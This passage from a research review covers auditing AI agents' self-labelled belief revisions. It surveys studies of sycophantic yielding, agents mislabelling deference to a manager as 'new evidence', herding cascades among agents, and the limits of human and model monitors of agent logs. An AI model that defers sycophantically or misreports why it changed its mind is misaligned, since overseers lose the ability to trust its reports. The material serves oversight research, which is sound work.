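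### BeliefScope: evidence and pressure in one design

*BeliefScope*, from October 2026, applies the same two-by-two design in an experiment with 36 scenarios from 12 fields, such as healthcare, finance and engineering. In one scenario, the model judges whether a patient with a respiratory illness should receive antibiotics. The evidence is a lab culture that grows a pathogenic bacterium, along with new signs of lung infection. The pressure is a message from the clinic's director, who wants a prescription before the holiday closure. The evidence and the pressure both favour the claim in half the scenarios and both oppose it in the rest.

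The model answers in three formats: a probability from 0 to 100, a choice (oppose, uncertain or support), and a recommended action on a five-level scale. For the choice and the action, the researchers compared every answer the model gave with an input to every answer it gave without that input. The effect is the share of pairs in which the input moved the answer toward the favoured conclusion, minus the share in which it moved it away, so it runs from −1 to 1.

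The main experiment used two small open models, with three runs per condition. The table gives the estimates with their 95% intervals.

| Model and format | Effect of evidence | Effect of pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, probability | 5.6 points (−2.1 to 10.1) | 0.6 points (−2.6 to 3.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, choice | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) |
| Qwen3-8B, action | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.30) |
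| Llama 3.1 8B, probability | 0.6 points (−7.8 to 9.0) | −8.6 points (−13.8 to −3.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choice | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, action | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.24) | −0.02 (−0.15 to 0.08) |

Qwen's choices changed more in response to evidence than to pressure, but its recommended actions changed more in response to pressure. An auditor who measured choices would label the changes "new evidence", while one who measured recommended actions would label them "deference". The auditor therefore has to rerun the agent with the same response format it used when it made the revision, for example by asking for a recommendation if the agent changed a recommendation.

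Pressure lowered Llama's probabilities for the conclusion the stakeholder wanted. This breaks the worked example's assumption that an input never prevents a switch. An instruction to resist pressure had a similar effect on a third model, Gemma 3 12B. Its average movement toward the stakeholder's view fell by 9 points, but the total amount it moved in either direction rose by about 7, so it was partly moving against the pressure.

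The estimates also depend on what replaces the pressure in the control condition. In one control, the director asks only to receive the final decision. In another, the director asks the panel to decide as the case material supports, which favours neither answer but encourages the model to look at the evidence. Pressure moved Qwen's actions by 0.26 relative to the first control and by −0.04 relative to the second. An overseer who replaces the manager's opinion with "please go by the evidence" would likewise underestimate deference, so the replacement should not include guidance on how to decide.

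In that comparison, evidence changed Qwen's actions more than pressure did under both controls, the reverse of the main result. The most likely explanation is a difference in sampling settings, which is a good reason to run an audit with the settings the agent used at work. The control for evidence is also debatable. In the antibiotics case, the no-evidence condition mentions a provisional decision to prescribe but gives no finding to support it. Under the test for choosing labels, that decision counts as somebody's verdict, so the "neither" condition may already contain a reason to defer.

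The number of reruns an audit needs depends on the model. Qwen made the same choice in all three runs in 97.9% of cases, while Llama did so in only 48.6%.

*BeliefScope* also tested whether a rule could identify individual cases with a planted effect. The researchers calibrated the rule on one set of partly simulated cases, then applied it unchanged to six new sets. A strong effect remained detectable even when only 10% of cases had it. With a moderate effect, the rule ranked cases fairly well but began to miss the standards set for it. Results were worst when the effect was both moderate and rare.

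When mislabelling is rare, a test's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags. Suppose the agent made 10 of every 100 revisions out of deference but labelled them as something else. If a test catches 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90, then 9 of its 17 flags are wrong. The overseer could use such a test to estimate how often the agent mislabels, after correcting for the test's known error rates, but shouldn't use it to accuse the agent of mislabelling any particular revision.

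### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measures the two kinds of change separately. When a model answered correctly, a user proposed a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" If the model gave in, the researchers called it "unsupported yielding". When a model answered incorrectly, it received a reference note with supporting evidence, and they counted a corrected answer as "rational updating". In a third version, the user presented the same note as their own claim, beginning with "I think".

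| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same note as the user's claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The first two columns of figures cover different sets of questions, one the model had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly, so the difference between them doesn't show which influence is stronger. The last two columns are directly comparable. All four models relied less on the same facts when those facts seemed to come from a user, so an audit that removes an opinion should keep the evidence attributed to its original sender.

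The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset cut its yielding by 33 points, but also cut its updating by 49 to 54. Training it to accept evidence on maths problems raised its updating after a reference note by 15 points, but also raised its yielding by 12. Training for both aims still failed to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

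If a developer trains an agent to defer less, its overall revision rate will fall whether it has become better at resisting pressure or just more stubborn. Reruns with only the evidence would show which happened, which is a reason to repeat the whole audit after any such training, not just the opinion-only part.

### Whether the cause is visible inside the model

The same experiments give some reason to doubt that a monitor could skip the reruns and tell from a model's activations whether evidence or pressure caused a change. Using a set of factual questions, the researchers ranked each model's internal components by how much they contributed to yielding to pressure and to updating on evidence. Of the 50 most important neurons for each behaviour, 32 to 45 were the same, depending on the model, as were 26 to 35 of the top 50 attention heads, the components that move information between words.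 Pressure and evidence also shifted activations, on average, in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity around 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Some of this overlap may have little to do with why the answer changed, because both behaviours end with the model producing a different answer, and the components that write out an answer would show up in both lists. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separated those components from the ones that carry an opinion. They compared prompts containing a user's wrong opinion with prompts that had no opinion but swapped the letters attached to two answers. Both kinds of prompt change the letter the model should or does give.

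In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to affect the final position in the prompt around layer 12, before the model started retrieving its answer at layer 17. A small set of early attention heads carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions but barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same when the questions had no answer letters. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

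This is more promising for a monitor, although Chen and colleagues compared opinions with other prompts, not with genuine documents. They also found that a bare "Are you sure?" used a distinct set of heads, which suppressed the original answer, so a monitor watching only the opinion heads would miss it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) report that genuine and sycophantic agreement lie along separate directions in a model's activations, and that they could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the other. But genuine agreement isn't the same as changing an answer because of new evidence. For now, an overseer could use readings from inside the model to choose which revisions to rerun, but would still need to rerun them.

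### Withdrawing the cited evidence

An easier test is to leave the history alone and tell the agent that its source is no longer valid, for example, "The auditors have retracted their report." If the label was right and nothing else supports the conclusion, the agent's probability should fall. This tests whether the belief still depends on the audit, while a rerun tests whether the audit originally changed it. The results can differ because the agent may have found other support since then.

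*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* shows why a fall is weaker evidence than it seems. In the simplest task, a model chooses among candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and if no one has priority, the highest score wins. The model picks candidate B, who has priority, and the user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. The answer should change in cases where another candidate has the highest score and stay the same in cases where B does.

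Ten open-weight models, all starting from the right answer, answered correctly 93.1% of the time when a retraction should have changed the answer, but only 46.7% of the time when it should not have. A tester who used only the first kind of case would have concluded that the models handled retractions well, when many of them were dropping whatever the retraction affected. In some of the written reasoning, the model left out a candidate that had lost priority and compared only the others.

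Brief reasoning raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Across four datasets, instructions to review the remaining evidence improved accuracy by only about 3 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Doyle's truth maintenance system would have kept the answers that had another reason to support them.

A withdrawal test for revision labels therefore needs both kinds of case. Retracting a document unrelated to the claim would also help. If the agent's confidence in "the first supplier is unsafe" falls just as far when someone retracts a brochure about office furniture, the agent is reacting to the word "retracted", and the fall after the audit's retraction is weak evidence about whether the label is accurate.

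### Whether the agent could have found the answer itself

An agent that gives up an answer it can work out has a different problem from one that never had a reliable answer. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles to separate the two in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. Eight models from eight developers answered with reasoning switched off, and a scripted user then pushed a wrong answer three times. The researchers counted a puzzle as one a model could solve if at least 80% of the model's first answers in the twelve other versions of the same conversation were right, and as one it couldn't solve if at most 20% were.

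On difficult puzzles, models adopted the user's answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve (11 of 310) and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't (114 of 321). Yang and colleagues call the first case a flip and the second deference. Both would appear as "deference" in a revision log, but an agent that flips needs to stick to its own answer, while one that defers needs more time, a tool or a simpler question.

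Maximum reasoning stopped both models tested at that setting from adopting the wrong answer in conversations about difficult puzzles. The rate fell from 19.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to zero for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's share of correct first answers rose from 24% to 98%. An overseer can rerun a revision at a higher reasoning setting, with the opinion still in place, to see whether the agent would have resisted that opinion with more thought.

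That won't help where there is nothing to verify. On personal choices, the eight models endorsed what the user wanted in 77% of conversations. Maximum reasoning reduced this from 44% to 25% for Sonnet but made almost no difference for Luna, which stayed at about 90%. Choosing a supplier is only partly verifiable, since the agent can check the licence fee but not how much the company should value a friendly support team. An audit would benefit from sampling more heavily from the parts of a recommendation that nobody can check.

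In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) judged how settled a model's answer was by its consistency instead of its correctness. They asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times, then suggested a random wrong answer. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 13.9% of the time when it had always given the same answer and 29.9% when its answers had varied. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%. An audit already needs repeated runs, and these will also show how settled the agent's earlier answer was. A settled answer can still be wrong, so it doesn't prove that the agent knew better.

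### A bare "Are you sure?"

Models change their answers when a user asks "Are you sure?", even though the question contains no fact and states no view. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. A request to reconsider changed 4 to 11% of their judgments, and an explicit contradiction changed 15 to 34%. Jittham didn't test repeating the question without expressing doubt, so some of the 4 to 11% may be ordinary variation.

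Huang and Zhang (2026) include that control in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed conversations about 240 short moral scenarios with eleven recent commercial models, with and without the user's challenge and with everything else identical. The models that changed their answers most after a stated opinion were not the ones that changed most after a challenge with no opinion in it. Across ten models, the two rankings had an average correlation of about zero. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 points more often than in the control after a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after the opinion and 22 points after the challenge.

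A company therefore can't test its agent with stated opinions and assume that bare challenges will have the same effect. It also can't rely on results for a similar model, because *Who Flips?* (2026) found that seven frontier models differed widely in how often counterarguments made them abandon correct answers, even when their accuracy was similar. The effects in Huang and Zhang's experiment were also about 40 points larger in scenarios where a model's own answers were close to evenly split than in those where it always gave the same answer, so an audit made up of easy cases would miss most of the effect.

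When an agent changes its answer after being asked "Are you sure?", the right label depends on what it did after the question. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the sum under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing any new working. The first change should be labelled recalculation, with the question recorded as its prompt, and the second should be labelled deference to a doubt that the agent inferred from the question. To check whether the question mattered, the overseer can delete it, keep the request for a final answer, and count how often the agent still changes its mind.

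## Using the labels in review: what to read first and how to count sources

An agent on long tasks can revise its beliefs far more often than a reviewer can check, so the reviewer has to choose which revisions to read. Labels can guide that choice even if they are often wrong, as long as problems are more common under some labels than others.

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 revisions in a month, and 50 of them are unwarranted deference, such as adopting a manager's view on a subject the manager knows nothing about. The agent labels 100 revisions "deference", of which 80 are warranted and 20 are not. It labels the other 30 cases of unwarranted deference as something else, mostly "new evidence".

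A reviewer who reads the 100 "deference" entries will come across 20 problems, compared with an average of 5 in 100 random entries. The labels make reading four times as productive, even though the agent mislabelled most of the cases the reviewer was looking for. But the other 900 entries still contain 30 problems, and labels can do harm if reviewers read less because of them. A reviewer who used to read 500 random entries a month came across about 25 problems. Reading only the 100 "deference" entries would reduce that to 20.

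### What to read first

The value of reading an entry depends on how likely it is to be a problem, p, and how much the company would lose if nobody caught it, L:

priority = p × L

In the example, p is 20/100, or 0.20, for "deference" entries and 30/900, or 0.033, for the rest. An entry with another label therefore deserves the same priority as a "deference" entry if six times as much is at stake. Reviewers should read a "new evidence" entry about who may see customers' medical records before a "deference" entry about the colour of a login page.

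Suppose also that a fifth of the entries under each label would do 10 units of harm if wrong, and the rest would do 1 unit. The reviewer has time for 100 entries.

| How the reviewer picks 100 entries | Problems among them | Loss those problems would cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 5 | 14 |
| High stakes only, at random | 5 | 50 |
| All the "deference" entries | 20 | 56 |
| Highest p × L first | about 7 | 67 |
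| Highest p × L first, with 10 picks at random | about 7 | 64 |

Given these numbers, the reviewer should first read the high-stakes entries labeled as deference, then the other high-stakes entries, then the remaining deference entries. The company should set the stakes for each kind of decision in advance, because the agent could also misjudge the stakes if it rated them itself.

The random picks use 3 units, but reviewers need them to estimate p, because reading only "deference" entries can't show how many problems have other labels. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. Finding 3 problems in 90 random entries would suggest 30 in 900, but the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 85, so it makes sense to pool several months of random checks before changing the priorities.

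### Five reports or one

When several agents agree on a conclusion, reviewers also have to judge how much support it has. Suppose five agents report that the first supplier is unsafe, and each report alone would raise the odds of that from even to 4 to 1. If the reports are independent, together they raise the odds to 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. If all five repeat one audit, they justify odds of only 4 to 1, or 80%.

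The source field in each agent's log can show which case it is, provided the reviewer can follow it back to the start.

| Agent | Source in its log | Where that source got it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The security audit | The auditors' own tests |
| B | Agent A's summary | The audit |
| C | A news article | The audit |
| D | A vendor-risk service | Not recorded |
| E | A network test it ran | The test itself |

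If the service based its rating on the audit but the record doesn't link the two, a reviewer who follows the links will count three separate sources (the audit, the service and the network test) and arrive at odds of 64 to 1. There are only two separate sources, so the odds should be 16 to 1, a quarter of that.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a proposal for agents with long-term memory, counts two entries as independent only if each leads back to at least one recognised original source and they share no such source. Under this rule, Agent D's report would add nothing until someone found out what the service relied on. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that independence can also depend on the claim, since two articles may share a measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another. Companies can't yet look up which systems keep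 these links intact, because Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain.

Comparing the wording of the reports won't replace the links. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this for two identical reports. If each favours the claim 4 to 1, the right probability is 80% when the second is a copy and 94% when it is independent. A rule that uses only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

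Bara also tested the problem on a small language model, which read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. A program then combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, 26% with 32 estimates from the same memo, and 93% with 16 estimates from 16 separate memos. Software that grouped reports by similar wording helped little, because it responded to changes in style but hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of original sources.

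### Why "count each source once" can be too strict

A second agent that reads the audit for itself may notice something the first one missed. Its report then adds something, though less than a new audit would. If the errors in m reports have a correlation of ρ, the reports are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. This is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair is equally correlated. In Bara's experiment, ρ would have been 0.33 if the agents had misread the memo in unrelated ways, making five readings worth 2.2 independent reports. But copies of the same model tended to make the same mistakes. Putting Bara's estimate of that tendency into the formula raises ρ to about 0.81, and five readings are then worth only 1.2.

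Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured the effect of telling a model to count each source once. They gave four models invented cases with two sources and three reports from each, and calculated the correct probability for every case. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors were independent, but as only one if they were exact copies.

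Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases where the reports had independent errors, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers less accurate when the errors were independent and improved them by about as much when the reports were copies. A revision log should therefore record whether an agent opened the audit or only read a colleague's summary of it.

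### Whether AI readers make use of a source label

The first reader of a log will often be another model. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) comes closest to testing a source label directly. In it, four AI judges each judged 80 false claims about invented people after seeing news reports from invented outlets. The table shows how often they accepted the claims.

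| What the judge saw | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same three, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| The same three, with a table of their original sources | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three reworded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
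| The reworded reports, with a note that they are one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The two small models mostly treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. It accepted claims backed by one report 64% of the time, and three copies should count the same as one report, but with the note it accepted none of the claims. The note seems to have reduced its trust in the source as well as correcting the count.

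Removing the copies before the judge sees them works better for weak readers. Metales and colleagues planted claims in 15,084 real news articles and had software show the judge one report from each group of copies. This cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%, and the share of true claims it accepted by 2.4 percentage points. The software found copies by their wording, and the same kind of detector missed all 600 articles that three language models had reworded. A log with intact source links would not have this weakness.

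These judges are old or small, but stronger models can also fail to use information about a source that they report correctly when asked. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* by Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.5 read medical papers, some of which reported the same clinical trial. When asked directly which of two papers came from a separate trial, it was right all 10 times in each of three cases. But when asked in a separate conversation to weigh the evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent support all five times in each case. In two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four times in five to none.

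Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap when they swapped the track records of two sources that disagreed. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both identified the more reliable source at least 99% of the time. The swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time but had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's. Two other Qwen models were given a structured list of the evidence, and adding a rule for weighing it increased the effect of the track records by 39 and 47 points. An AI reviewer will probably need a similar rule along with the labels.

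Access to the original material isn't enough either. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a shared-feed experiment in which agents that read the same material accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the originals reviewed the decision. The study suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself.

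### Information cascades

Agents can also agree because each one copied those before it, which economists call an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper.

Suppose agents decide one after another which of two suppliers, A or B, is safer. Each has a private clue that is right four times in five, and can see the earlier agents' choices but not their clues. The first two agents' clues favour B, so both choose it. The third agent can infer those clues, which together give odds of 16 to 1 for B. Even if its own clue favours A, the odds are still 4 to 1 for B, so it sensibly chooses B too.

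The third agent would have made this choice whatever its clue was, so the fourth agent learns nothing from it. The fourth agent is in the same position, and so is every later agent. Even if a hundred agents agree, the reviewer still has evidence worth only 16 to 1. Under these assumptions, the group settles on the wrong supplier about 6% of the time, however many agents join. A majority vote among a hundred agents that each used only their own clue would almost never be wrong.

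Accurate labels would expose the cascade, because the first two entries would cite new evidence and most of the others would list deference to earlier agents as a reason. If each agent also recorded an estimate before seeing the others' choices, the reviewer could recover the clues that the cascade had hidden.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues looked for this kind of behaviour in 168,480 agents built on 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents worked alone, while others could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The design follows Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download.

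When agents could see the counts, their recommendations moved away from those of agents working alone. With the songs in random order, the shift was about nine times as large as in Music Lab. With the most popular songs first, it was about four times as large, and in all 13 models the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents working alone did. People's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices did not do so consistently. The comparison with people is loose because the people listened to real music. There is also no right answer when choosing a song, and the agents had no reason to be accurate.

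Stronger models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the popular songs were at the top. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for agents handling applications in sequence. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The tasks differ too much to show which pattern is more typical. A company can check its own system by running some agents alone and comparing their answers with the group's.

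Conformity also persists in recent models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model answered each fill-in-the-blank question 100 times, then again with a list of other participants who had all picked the less popular of two words. If the model sometimes used that word on its own, listing one participant increased the word's share of answers by 22 percentage points, and listing ten increased it by 49. Going from five participants to ten made little difference. The models almost never adopted a word with a very different meaning.

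The task covers only ten sentences, and other people's word choices are reasonable evidence of which word fits. But the result suggests that agreement among agents is least informative when both answers are plausible, as is often the case in a choice between two decent suppliers.

### What people do when they check an agent's work

The yield calculation assumes that a reviewer who reads a problem entry will recognise the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. In the study, 36 people used a coding agent on short programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

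Few of the failures came from not looking. Participants did something beyond running the required check in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of these, they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its code. In 40, they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. (They fixed the other two by less targeted means.)

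If reviewers of belief revisions did no better, they would correct about 8 of the 20 problems among the "deference" entries, and about 2 problems in a random 100 entries. A label might help with the generic checking, because "deference to the manager, message 31" gives the reviewer a particular question to ask. It would help less if the reviewer opened message 31 and didn't see what was wrong with it. Experience also mattered. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

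Models that review other agents also miss a lot. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether a monitor can find an agent's consequential choices and the evidence for them. In one part, eight models read 100 real coding sessions, each up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had done, and had to identify the choice that needed checking. They cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55% of sessions. The average for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest sessions to 42% in the longest.

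The researchers then organised the same material with a program that makes no judgments. For each activity, it grouped the user's request, the agent's actions and the agent's reply, with links to the original text. All eight models then found correct evidence more often, by 3 to 12 points. In two other tests, evidence-finding sometimes improved while understanding of the choice got worse. The program didn't label why the agent had changed its mind, so the gains show that an organised record helps, and a revision log would also provide one.

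Sun and colleagues also connected the program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on five research tasks. In one, data meant for validation had leaked into training and produced an apparent improvement. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the added review, and in none without it. The researchers built the tasks around known problems, so the results don't show how often the review would help in ordinary work.

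### When a tidy label makes people less careful

People tend to accept even wrong suggestions from a system, a tendency called automation bias. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a review and position paper, that agents make this worse by asking for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. They also warn that explanations and logs can increase misplaced trust, since even a wrong explanation may set the reader's first impression.

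A revision label such as "New evidence: security audit, B2" also looks as though someone has checked it, even if the agent wrote it after giving in to the manager. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes a record that people fill in but never check as "a stamp with more boxes". Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues found the same effect with language models in 2025, but people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could spot an inconsistency. So the pointer to the page or message should be at least as prominent as the label.

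Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues collect would fit a revision log:

- **Commit first.** The reviewer sees the old belief, the new belief and the inputs, and writes down a likely cause before the agent's label appears.
- **Ask a question.** Before approving an important change, the reviewer answers "What would change your mind?" and compares the answer with the agent's own field for what would reverse the change.
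- **Plant errors.** The company slips in entries with labels it knows to be wrong and counts how many the reviewer catches.
- **Separate the roles.** Nobody reviews a recommendation they stand to gain from, so the purchasing manager doesn't approve deference to the purchasing manager.

These remedies have drawbacks. People tend to dislike systems that make them think first, and an employer could use the planted errors to rate staff. The effect of reminders may also fade quickly. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger study.

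Reviewers should look at totals as well as single entries. Lumbroso gives an example from Virginia, where judges could follow or ignore a recommendation for alternative punishment without recording a reason. A later study found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24% longer than those they gave White defendants with the same risk score. That pattern appeared only when researchers analysed many cases together. Similarly, forty entries in a month where the agent deferred to the purchasing manager would look odd in a revision log, even if each one looked normal by itself.

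### The missing trial

None of these studies gave revision labels to some reviewers and withheld them from others. Metales and colleagues came closest, but they tested AI judges and labelled only the source. We therefore don't yet know whether labels help people who oversee agents, but a fairly simple trial could answer this.

The experimenters would plant the cause of each revision so that they knew the right label, then have the agent write its own labels and leave any mistakes in. One group of reviewers would see the beliefs before and after each change and the inputs the agent had read. A second group would also see the agent's labels. In place of the labels, a third group would see equally neat notes on details unrelated to the cause, such as file sizes, to test whether tidiness alone makes people less careful. All reviewers would have the same amount of time, which would not be enough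 to read everything.

The main result would be the number of problems each group caught, weighted by stakes. The experimenters should report mislabelled entries separately, because any false assurance from the labels would show up there. Suppose there are 50 problems, and reviewers without labels catch 40% of them, or 20. The agent labelled 20 of the 50 correctly, and reviewers with labels catch 80% of those, or 16. They would then need to catch only 4 of the 30 mislabelled problems to match the other group, so labels would reduce the total caught only if the catch rate on mislabelled problems fell from 40% to below about 13%.

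The trial would have to be larger than the programming study. If reviewers without labels catch 39% of problems, as participants in that study did, each group needs to judge about 150 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so if each reviewer judges six problems, each group might need twice as many judgments, about 300 from 50 reviewers.

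It would also be worth measuring whether the labels help reviewers understand the agent. In a test that Lumbroso proposes for decision records, a reader who has seen only the record predicts what the agent would have decided if one fact had been different, and a rerun with that fact changed checks the prediction. In the supplier case, reviewers would predict whether the agent would still have chosen the second supplier without the manager's message. If reviewers with labels predicted no better than those without, the labels would have added little to their understanding, however many problems the reviewers caught.
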